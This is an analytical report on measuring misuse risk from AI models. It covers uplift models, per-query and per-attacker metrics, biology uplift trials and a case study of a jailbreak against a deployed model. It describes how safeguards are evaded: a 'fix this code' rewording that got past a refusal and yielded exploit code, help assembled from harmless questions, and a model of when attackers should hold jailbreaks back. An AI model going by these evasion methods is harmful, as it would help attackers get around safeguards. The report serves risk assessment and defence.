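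The argument is weaker for experts. A trained biologist might be stuck at only one or two steps and would recognise a correct answer, so a single leak could be valuable. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that people with the motive for a biological attack rarely also have the expertise and resources. This makes expert attackers less common, but a group that recruits one biologist would be much better placed than a lone novice to use a leaked answer.

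### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues turn the argument about novices into an estimate of yearly risk. Their uplift model has five inputs:

1. The number of misuse attempts that novices begin each year.
2. The time that each novice is willing to invest, as a distribution, since most people give up early.
3. A success curve, which gives the chance of success after a given amount of time. There is one curve for people with no AI assistant and another for people with an unguarded one.
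4. The evasion cost, which comes from red-team hours and an allowance for account bans.
5. The expected damage from each success.

Experts on the threat estimate the attempts, the time invested, the damage and the success curve without an assistant. They use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the curve for an unguarded assistant. The risk in any scenario is then:

*risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success*

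The average covers everyone who makes an attempt, with each person's chance read off the curve at the time they invest.

No one measures the success curve for a guarded assistant directly. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards leave the work itself unchanged and only add time to it:

*chance with safeguards after (w + e) months = chance without safeguards after w months*

Here *w* is the time the work would take with an unguarded assistant, and *e* is the extra time spent getting the requests in that work past the safeguards. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

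The paper's equation for the risk without an assistant appears to contain a mistake. It uses the success curve for an unguarded assistant, although the paper defines a separate curve for people without an assistant. With the equation as printed, any safeguard that slowed attackers would give a negative uplift, implying that releasing the model made people safer than never building it. The calculations below use the no-assistant curve.

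Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, the model treats the number of attempts as fixed. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries that many malicious people of ordinary ability would act if they had an easy way to kill millions. If he is right, better AI help would increase the number of attempts as well as the chance that each one succeeds. A developer could allow for this by assuming more attempts in the scenario with an assistant.

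The model also assumes that AI affects risk only by saving time. An assistant might instead help someone choose a plan that would do more damage if it succeeded.

### A worked case

The numbers in this example are all invented. Twenty actors make one attempt each in a year. Fourteen (70%) work for three months, four (20%) for six months and two (10%) for twelve. With no model, the chance of success is zero until late in the year and 1% at twelve months. With an unguarded model, it is zero at three months, 1% at six, 2.5% at nine and 4% at twelve.

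Suppose that safeguards delay every actor by three months. An actor who works for twelve months then gets as far as they would have in nine without safeguards, and one who works for six months gets only as far as they would have in three.

| Scenario | 14 actors, 3 months | 4 actors, 6 months | 2 actors, 12 months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.02 |
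| Unguarded model | 0 | 1% | 4% | 0.12 |
| Safeguards that cost 3 months | 0 | 0 | 2.5% | 0.05 |

At these rates, attackers would succeed once every 50 years without the model, once every eight years with an unguarded model and once every 20 years with a guarded one. The guarded model's uplift is 0.03 successes a year (0.05 − 0.02), compared with 0.10 for the unguarded model. If each success killed 10,000 people, the guarded model would add 300 expected deaths a year and the unguarded one 1,000.

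Most of the risk comes from a few patient actors. The 14 actors who give up after three months add no risk in any scenario, and the two who invest a year account for all the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A red-team trial in which people work for a day or two may therefore test the safeguards against the actors who pose the least risk.

Short delays do little to reduce the risk. If the success curve rises steadily between the stated points, safeguards that delay an attacker by one month instead of three would reduce expected successes only from 0.12 to about 0.10. A delay of seven hours, the time AISI's experts needed to jailbreak one recent model, would make almost no difference to a project that takes months. A six-month delay would reduce expected successes to 0.02, the same as with no model.

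With a nine-month delay, the formula gives a risk of zero, which is lower than the risk with no model. That would be true only if attackers wasted nine months trying to get past the safeguards when they could have worked without the model. A cautious developer should never assume a chance of success lower than attackers would have without the model.

For a project with many forbidden questions, the time spent on evasion depends mainly on whether one jailbreak works for all of them, which is what the per-attacker probability measures. For example, suppose that nine months of work involve 130 such questions. An attacker who has only narrow jailbreaks and needs four hours to get each answer would spend 520 hours on evasion, or about three months of full-time work. With a universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find, the attacker would spend one week plus the time to type the questions.

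When the delay builds up question by question, it is also shorter for people with shorter projects. The four actors with six months would then get as far as they would in 4.5 months with an unguarded model. Expected successes would total 0.07 instead of 0.05, although the two most patient actors would still lose three months.

If a universal jailbreak becomes public, evading the safeguards takes almost no time and every actor returns to the unguarded curve, with 0.12 expected successes a year. The uplift rises from 0.03 to 0.10. Publication matters more here than private discovery. If each of the 20 actors has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak immediately and otherwise loses three months, expected successes rise only from 0.05 to 0.0507. If instead there is a 50% chance that a hobbyist publishes one and it keeps working, they rise to 0.085, an increase 50 times as large. For a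 public product, the any-attacker probability for everyone who might publish a method can therefore matter more than the per-attacker probability for would-be terrorists.

The per-query rate barely changes. Even if all 20 actors got 130 harmful answers each, the total would be 2,600 in a year. On a service with a billion queries a day, that is about 0.007 per million queries. It would take about 420 million queries with no harmful answers to show that the rate was below that level, and that test would still not show whether the 2,600 answers had gone to 20 people or 2,600.

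### How quickly a developer has to respond

A public jailbreak causes harm only after a delay, because attackers still have to do the work an attack requires. Clymer and colleagues estimate this delay by simulating a public jailbreak. With their example parameters, the yearly risk is steady while the safeguards work, starts rising when a universal jailbreak appears, and crosses the developer's threshold three months later. It eventually settles at a higher level.

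Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by repairing the safeguards or restricting access to the model. In the simulation, this leaves two months to spare. They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

The invented case has a similar delay. Even with an unguarded model, no one can succeed in the first three months, so the first extra successes would come more than three months after publication. How soon the total crosses the developer's limit depends on how close it was before. A limit of 0.11 expected successes a year leaves much more time to act than a limit of 0.06.

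One of the simulation's three assumptions is that a model whose safeguards have failed behaves like an unguarded model. This is probably too pessimistic, since many jailbreaks make answers less useful and some account bans would continue.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that an attacker's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and the model available. Someone who has struggled for months with a guarded model might make more progress than this assumption implies, because they would know which questions had held them up.

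The remaining assumption, that a public jailbreak leaves the number and timing of attempts unchanged, is the hardest to defend. News of a working method could attract people who had given up or had never tried. If the news doubled the number of attempts in the invented case, expected successes would rise to 0.24 a year instead of 0.12.

An attacker could also save answers while the jailbreak works. The uplift model assumes that a novice needs a fixed number of answers each day and gains nothing from more, so saving them has no benefit. This is partly right, because no one can ask about a failed step before it has failed. But a novice can ask the foreseeable questions in one afternoon, so a repair after a month does not return the novice to the guarded curve. A developer that relies on quick repairs should test how much of a project depends on questions that arise only during the work.

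### Where the per-query rate is the right measure

Many harms can result from a single answer, and many of these involve no attacker. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) proposes rating an answer by how likely it is to harm the particular user who receives it.

In *Safe for Whom?*, advising someone with no income to take on major debt and advising a victim of domestic violence to confront the abuser alone both rank near the top of the scale. The same advice might do no harm to a different user. Neither user is trying to get past a safeguard, so a trial with red teamers would provide no information about these cases.

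For harms of this kind, *h* is nearly linear, so expected harm is the number of queries times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 per million means 1,000 bad answers a day. If one in 500 of those puts someone in hospital, two people are hospitalized each day, and halving the failure rate would reduce that to one.

A rate can still mislead if its denominator includes many people who are not at risk. Suppose one query in 10,000 comes from someone in danger at home, and the model gives these users bad advice 1% of the time. They face that risk every time they ask, but the rate over all traffic is only one per million. The developer should report the rate for the people at risk as well as the overall rate.

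The per-query rate is also the better measure for harms that add up across users. A thousand fraudsters who each get one convincing message can do about as much damage as one fraudster who gets a thousand. A model that helps each of the thousand once would count as safe under the per-attacker probability, because none of them has a universal jailbreak.

Per-query rates can also give early warning. A developer can count flagged outputs every day, while a trial with human attackers takes weeks or months. Suppose a classifier normally flags 1,000 outputs a day. With only random variation, most days would fall between about 940 and 1,060. If a jailbreak spreads online and adds 200 flagged outputs, the developer will see the increase immediately. Ten more from one careful attacker would not be noticeable in the total, though ten flags on a single account would stand out. The count also omits outputs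 from jailbreaks that evade the classifier.

### Weighting answers by the chance that someone acts on them

A per-query rate could give more weight to answers that are more likely to lead to harm. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose the following measure:

*expected harm = severity × chance that the user carries out the harmful act, given the answer*

They estimate the chance from the execution cost, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal difficulty involved. A language model scored each request's severity and execution cost, and human annotators checked the cost scores.

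Chen and colleagues found that the harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations were mostly easy to carry out. Their average difficulty was 1.35 in one collection and 1.13 in the other, on a scale where 5 is the hardest. Requests in four common safety benchmarks scored about 1.5 times as high on average. A developer that tests only on such benchmarks may therefore put too much weight on difficult plots and too little on the harms that users most often ask about.

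Models also refused more reliably when the requested act was harder to carry out. Among requests of middling severity, one of OpenAI's open models complied with 34% of those for the easiest acts and none of those for the hardest. Chen and colleagues call this inverse risk calibration, because an easy act is more likely to happen than a hard one of equal severity. Their finding supports using the per-query measure for everyday harms, which are common and which models are worse at refusing to help with.

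This doesn't mean developers should worry less about biological weapons. A severity scale from 1 to 5 counts a catastrophe as at most five times as bad as the mildest harm. Suppose one answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a million deaths, and another has a one-in-ten chance of leading to one death. The first answer is ten times worse in expected deaths. But if their severity is scored 5 and 3, the first seems tens of thousands of times less dangerous.

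The chance of execution also depends on the rest of the conversation. One answer out of the 130 in the worked case adds almost nothing to a novice's chance of success, but all 130 together add a good deal. To capture this effect, a measure would have to score all the answers one person received as a set, rather than score each one separately and add up the results.

Standard benchmarks do not measure the chance of execution. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity, but it classifies each response only by whether it violates a policy. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that such scores measure responses against a stated criterion and are not evidence of real harm.

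### Help assembled from permitted answers

Both measures assume that a harmful project needs answers that the model ought to refuse. But *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can get help with a forbidden task through questions that each look harmless. In that case, the per-query rate stays at zero because no single output counts as harmful, and so does the per-attacker probability, because the attacker has not found a universal jailbreak.

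Brown and colleagues tested the idea with 50 difficult biology questions. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused most of them and answered about 1% correctly. With help assembled from permitted answers, about half were answered correctly. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were guesses, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a long project. The result is good evidence that refusals can make protection look stronger than it is, but weak evidence about how far a novice would get with such a project.

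Dividing up the task and combining the answers would be hard for a novice, but Brown and colleagues automated both steps in their experiment, so a developer can't rely on that difficulty as a safeguard.

Measuring how long attackers take to evade safeguards accounts for split-up requests better than testing for a universal jailbreak does. Clymer and colleagues let red teamers break up a request and combine material from any number of conversations, and they grade only the information obtained, so any time spent combining the material counts as evasion time. A contest that requires one prompt to unlock every question would record no success for the same attacker.

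Detecting this kind of misuse requires examining all of a user's queries, since each one seems innocent by itself. Brown and colleagues found that defences that record each user's queries show promise. Attackers can respond by changing accounts, so these defences depend on identity checks that make new accounts hard to get. With these defences, the natural unit of measurement is the account or the person, as it is for the per-attacker probability.

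### What AI help adds in a laboratory

The uplift model depends heavily on the gap between the success curves with and without an unguarded model. If the gap is small, even a perfect universal jailbreak does little damage. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this gap, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

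Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI help either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead of the one without AI.

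Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. After seeing the data, the researchers chose a statistical model that pools all the tasks. Its estimated gain is about 1.4 times on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.3 times for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

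In the worked case, a 1.3-fold gain would raise the expected successes from 0.02 a year to 0.026 with an unguarded model, and a 2.35-fold gain would raise them to 0.047. Both are far below the invented figure of 0.12. On this evidence, a universal jailbreak of a mid-2025 model would have given novices much less help than the worked case assumes. But modest gains can compound, so a model that raised the chance of success by a third at each of five independent stages would raise the chance of completing all five about fourfold.

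The trial also supports the argument that novices need many answers and can't check them. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the trial, and few completed the sequence. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes that a novice gains nothing further after three fulfilled requests in a day. Three looks low for someone learning laboratory work from a chatbot, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, since many of the 23 prompts were presumably follow-ups or simple questions.

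Hong and colleagues report that the models often recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations, also found frequent incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding participants back. This matters for forecasts because newer models may give fewer wrong answers even if they can't teach hands-on skills.

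Skill still matters a lot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, also distinguishes knowledge from the practical ability that people usually gain through years of work.

Other trials have had mixed results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) list several. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds a more recent trial, which an AI developer ran before releasing its model.

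| Year | Participants | Setting | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 red teams | Attack plans on paper | No significant difference |
| 2024 | 100 people | Written answers | Mild gain at most, not significant |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of a gain |
| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | AI group ahead, but too few people to be sure |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
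| 2026 | 153 novices (Hong and colleagues) | Laboratory | No significant difference in completion |
| 2026 | 20 people (Reflection) | Plans on paper | No material gain, according to the developer |

AI help most clearly benefits novices in computer-based tasks, where they can use an answer without carrying it out by hand. Even there, people may get less from a model than it can offer. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI help scored 28% on a difficult virology test, compared with 22% for experts, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

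Reflection concludes that neither the new model nor Kimi K3, an existing one, offers material uplift, but its evidence is too weak to support this. Its trial compared how much the two models helped novices, which can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says that the result is not statistically significant and that one participant was a significant outlier. It has begun laboratory trials of more capable models, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026.

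The trial by Hong and colleagues may also understate what the models it tested could do. One of its organisers, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and that other developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The organiser proposes a new trial about every six months, and says this one cost $1.9 million. However, the participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, including a fully equipped laboratory and a clear set of tasks.

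A larger uplift in the laboratory would raise the overall danger less than proportionally. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. These figures would fit if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk, since multiplying that quarter by five doubles the total. The forecasters may also have doubted that success in a supervised laboratory would carry over to a secret one.

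### When each measure should govern

A developer should use the per-query rate when a single harmful answer is enough to cause damage and the damage is about the same whoever receives it. These cases include dangerous advice to vulnerable users, most failures without an attacker, and harms such as fraud that add up across many people. The developer should set the limit using the rate among the people at risk.

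The per-attacker probability should be the measure used when three conditions hold: the harm requires many connected answers, the person asking can't check them, and an unguarded model would noticeably raise that person's chance of success. A novice's attempt to make a biological weapon meets the first two conditions. The evidence on the third is weak for mid-2025 models and mostly missing for newer ones. Since a trial to measure the effect takes months and a new model can be released before it ends, a developer that can't rule out a large increase in the chance of success has good reason to act as though the third condition holds.

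If attackers can copy each other's methods, the limit should cover both the any-attacker probability and the time the developer needs to notice and repair a public jailbreak. A developer can accept a fairly high chance of a public jailbreak if it can reliably repair the safeguards long before anyone could finish a project. It can't rely on repairs once it has published a model's weights, because it cannot restrict access to copies that other people hold.

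The effort needed to evade safeguards is a better basis for decisions than either the per-query or the per-attacker measure when attackers can assemble help from permitted answers, or when partial jailbreaks save them a lot of time. It is less useful when a few answers are enough to cause great harm. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is hard to make for such threats, and they leave the fastest ones as an open problem. For an expert who lacks a single crucial answer, the relevant figure is the probability that the best available attack elicits that answer within the number of attempts the developer allows before closing the account.

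## Evidence from deployed models

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, three days after the model's public release. The case concerned cyberattacks rather than biology, but it is useful for comparing measures of risk because the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate the severity of a single jailbreak, and Anthropic published several figures about the model's safeguards.

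### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. On 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

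On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, describes the order as a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) also reports. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

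Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed outside description of the jailbreak. The company's founder, Katie Moussouris, wrote it after reading the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked Fable 5 to "review the code for security issues", it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code", it complied, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

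Anthropic argued that this bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, says that the technique found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same ones. The first statement did not mention that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

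This comparison shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not that the technique would fail on harder ones. The flaws were known or planted, so they were unlikely to show whether Fable 5 would find something that no other model could. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. A proper test of that claim would use the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

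The exploit code also fits poorly with Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, and it says the technique unblocked only requests in this "safety margin". But in a post after the redeployment, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers should block. This exploit may have been harmless, since much weaker models could write it, but the safeguards still let through a kind of output they were meant to stop.

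### The government's reasons and outside assessments

The government's reasons for its order come mostly from officials' remarks and unnamed sources, because the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared people could get around the model's guardrails. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously.

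People close to Anthropic, however, say that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models and gave no details of the threat. Officials say they had already spent hours asking it to act.

An official also told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. This helps explain why the two sides disagreed. Anthropic compared the answers in the Amazon report with what other models could produce, while the officials worried about what the model could do if someone got further past its safeguards. A narrow bypass is weak evidence that someone will get further, particularly when the developer has chosen to block many harmless requests near the boundary.

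Nolan also relays a report by Semafor, a news outlet, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris called the behaviour ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she says in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that the company was not paying her. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that other models could already do similar work. Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about what the researchers found.

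Moussouris also predicted that no one could fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it, but the classifier flags more of the harmless requests made during routine coding and debugging, which supports her point about the trade-off. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The centre's own account would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary.

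### Searches for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic said on 30 June that no one had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed one since, although several people claim to have broken the model.

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also distinguished between persuading the model not to refuse, which is possible with nearly all language models, and defeating the separate classifiers. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48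 Hours* (2026) relays another researcher's claim from just after the redeployment and describes it as an online rumour.

The failure of invited testers to find a universal jailbreak is stronger evidence. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", though CyberScoop reports 1,000 hours. If they spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, an attacker who works for 100 hours has at most about a 10% chance of finding one, at 95% confidence. If they spent 1,000 hours, the limit is 26%.

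The limits for a single domain would be higher. If the testers divided 1,000 hours equally between cyber and biology, the biology limit would be 45%. AISI's involvement probably makes the result more reassuring than these limits alone, because its experts have often needed only hours to break a model. But without knowing how long AISI spent on Fable 5, no one can compare it with the models AISI broke earlier.

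Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. It says it aims to make such a jailbreak require a lot of resources to produce and to detect its use quickly.

### What "over 99% blocked" measures

The new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in "over 99% of cases". This figure covers only attempts that use that technique, so it does not mean that Fable 5 stops 99% of attacks.

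If just under 1% of attempts with the technique get through, nearly 10,000 per million do. Someone who could retry freely would probably get at least one answer within 100 attempts, though account bans would make this harder. Anthropic also says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make retrying less useful.

The announcement does not give the number of attempts in the test. If Anthropic had made 1,000 attempts and blocked 995, the observed block rate would be 99.5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the share getting through would still be slightly above 1%. The announcement also doesn't describe how much the attempts differed. A classifier trained on one set of prompts may do worse on reworded requests, and an attacker who learns that one phrase no longer works will try others.

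The patch may have prevented very little harm in this case. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, users can still get the help described in the report from a different model. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic can enforce its chosen boundary against a known technique, but it gives almost no indication of how long a skilled person would need to find a new one.

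### A scale for grading jailbreaks

Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that developers and governments can agree on how serious a jailbreak is. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores jailbreaks on four axes and runs from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level should be several times as serious as the one below.

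| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the known method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
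| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a secret held by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow method uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not repair the weakness soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

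Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model jailbroken to find Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker something new. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon technique would also be CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, even though its prompt is only three words long and newspapers have printed it.

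Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against other companies' models can understate its risk. If three companies' models can all give the same dangerous help after a jailbreak, each company can score its own jailbreak at zero because attackers could use the other two models, even though fixing all three would remove that help. A model with public weights is a better baseline because no one can withdraw the copies.

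The scale grades a method, so it can't replace the per-query or per-attacker measure. Suppose 100 equally skilled people attack each of two models. One person breaks the first model and 30 people break the second, all with methods graded CJS-4. The worst grade is the same for both models, but the per-attacker probabilities are about 1% and 30%. The four scores also don't depend on how many harmful outputs a method has produced or how many queries the service receives, so they can't give a per-query rate. A jailbreak's grade can change while the model stays the same, if someone publishes the method or another company releases an equally capable model.

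The scale could still improve the per-attacker measure by setting a threshold for success. A developer could report the share of attackers who find a method graded CJS-3 or above within two weeks. This would separate serious discoveries from minor ones without requiring every successful method to be fully universal.

A version for biology would need to define capability gain differently. The cyber draft gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. With biological weapons, a method that helps only novices could be among the most dangerous, because it could greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. But the draft scores breadth because a broader method is more likely to help with every step of an attack, and that reason applies directly to biology.

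### Biology and the published figures

In biology, Anthropic could not have defended a similar bypass by pointing to weaker models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including capabilities not available elsewhere. This claim is much stronger than the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models supports, and it comes from Anthropic's own assessments, whose results the announcement does not include. But if it is even roughly correct, an unguarded Fable 5 meets the third condition for using the per-attacker probability, which is that access would noticeably raise a person's chance of success.

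Anthropic responded by launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it retrained the biology classifier to allow more harmless questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so most professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for their research.

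The published figures for Fable 5 use several units, and readers could easily take any of them for an overall measure of safety.

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 99% blocked | Attempts with one cyber technique | Other techniques |
| No universal jailbreak in 1,000 or more hours | Work by invited testers | The number of testers and the hours spent on biology |
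| About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Requests sent to a weaker model | Harmful answers from Fable 5 itself |
| "No evidence" of dangerous circumvention | Successes that a usage review detected | Successes that the review missed |

None of these is a rate of harmful outputs per million queries or a per-attacker probability. The testing hours come closest to a per-attacker probability, but converting them into one for biology requires knowing how many hours were spent on biology and something about the testers. OpenAI's deployment simulation does give per-query rates, but successful help with a biological weapon is probably far too rare for it to measure.

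### What production traffic can reveal

The change to the biology classifier shows why developers should not treat the number of blocked queries as a measure of harm. Suppose Fable 5 had been sending 10,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, 50 of them from people with bad intentions. An 85% reduction would leave 1,500 requests. If those still included the same 50, the threat would be unchanged even though the classifier blocked far fewer requests. The 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reported for earlier classifiers has the same limitation.

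Blocked queries are cases where the safeguards worked. Harmful outputs come from the queries that got through, and they are mixed in with an enormous number of harmless ones. A developer can search for the harmful outputs with a second classifier or human reviewers, but can count only the ones it recognises.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content. How reassuring this is depends on how many successes the review would have caught. If it detects each success independently with probability *d*, and there were *S* successes, then:

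*probability of finding none = (1 − d)ˢ*

If the review catches half of all successes, finding none rules out five or more at 95% confidence. If it catches one in ten, finding none rules out only 29 or more, and if it catches one in 100, only 299 or more. Anthropic has not said which of these rates is closest to the review's actual catch rate.

The detection rate is probably lowest for the most dangerous attackers, because a method that makes a harmful request look like ordinary research can get past both the classifier and the reviewers. A developer could estimate the rate by having red teamers hide successful attacks in production traffic and counting how many the reviewers find. This estimate would still overstate the rate for attacks that the red teamers had not thought of.

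Production traffic is much more informative once the developer knows what to look for. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. When someone reports a new method, the company can search those records for earlier uses and count the accounts involved. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was suspended, so every conversation should still have been available. A search could have shown whether other accounts had used the Amazon technique, though it might not have revealed who owned them.

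A thirty-day retention period is short compared with a biological weapons project. If someone used a secret jailbreak in March and the developer learned of the method in May, the conversations would have been deleted unless the developer had kept them for another reason, but the attacker could have saved the answers.

### Attackers who wait

An attacker may also have a working jailbreak and choose not to use it yet. A July 2026 post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that these attackers may be waiting for more capable models, and gives a simple model of the decision to wait.

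Waiting has a cost, because the developer may repair the weakness or someone else may discover and report it. The post assumes that a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so its chance of still working halves every *h* months. Waiting also has a benefit, because a later model can do more for the attacker. If model capabilities double every *τ* months, the post assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, if it still worked. The expected value of waiting *t* months, compared with using the jailbreak today, is therefore:

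*expected value = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)*

The value is highest when:

*t = h ÷ ln 2 − τ*

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The post uses a current doubling time of 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. With that figure, the attacker benefits from waiting if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value (using it today = 1) |
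|---|---|---|---|
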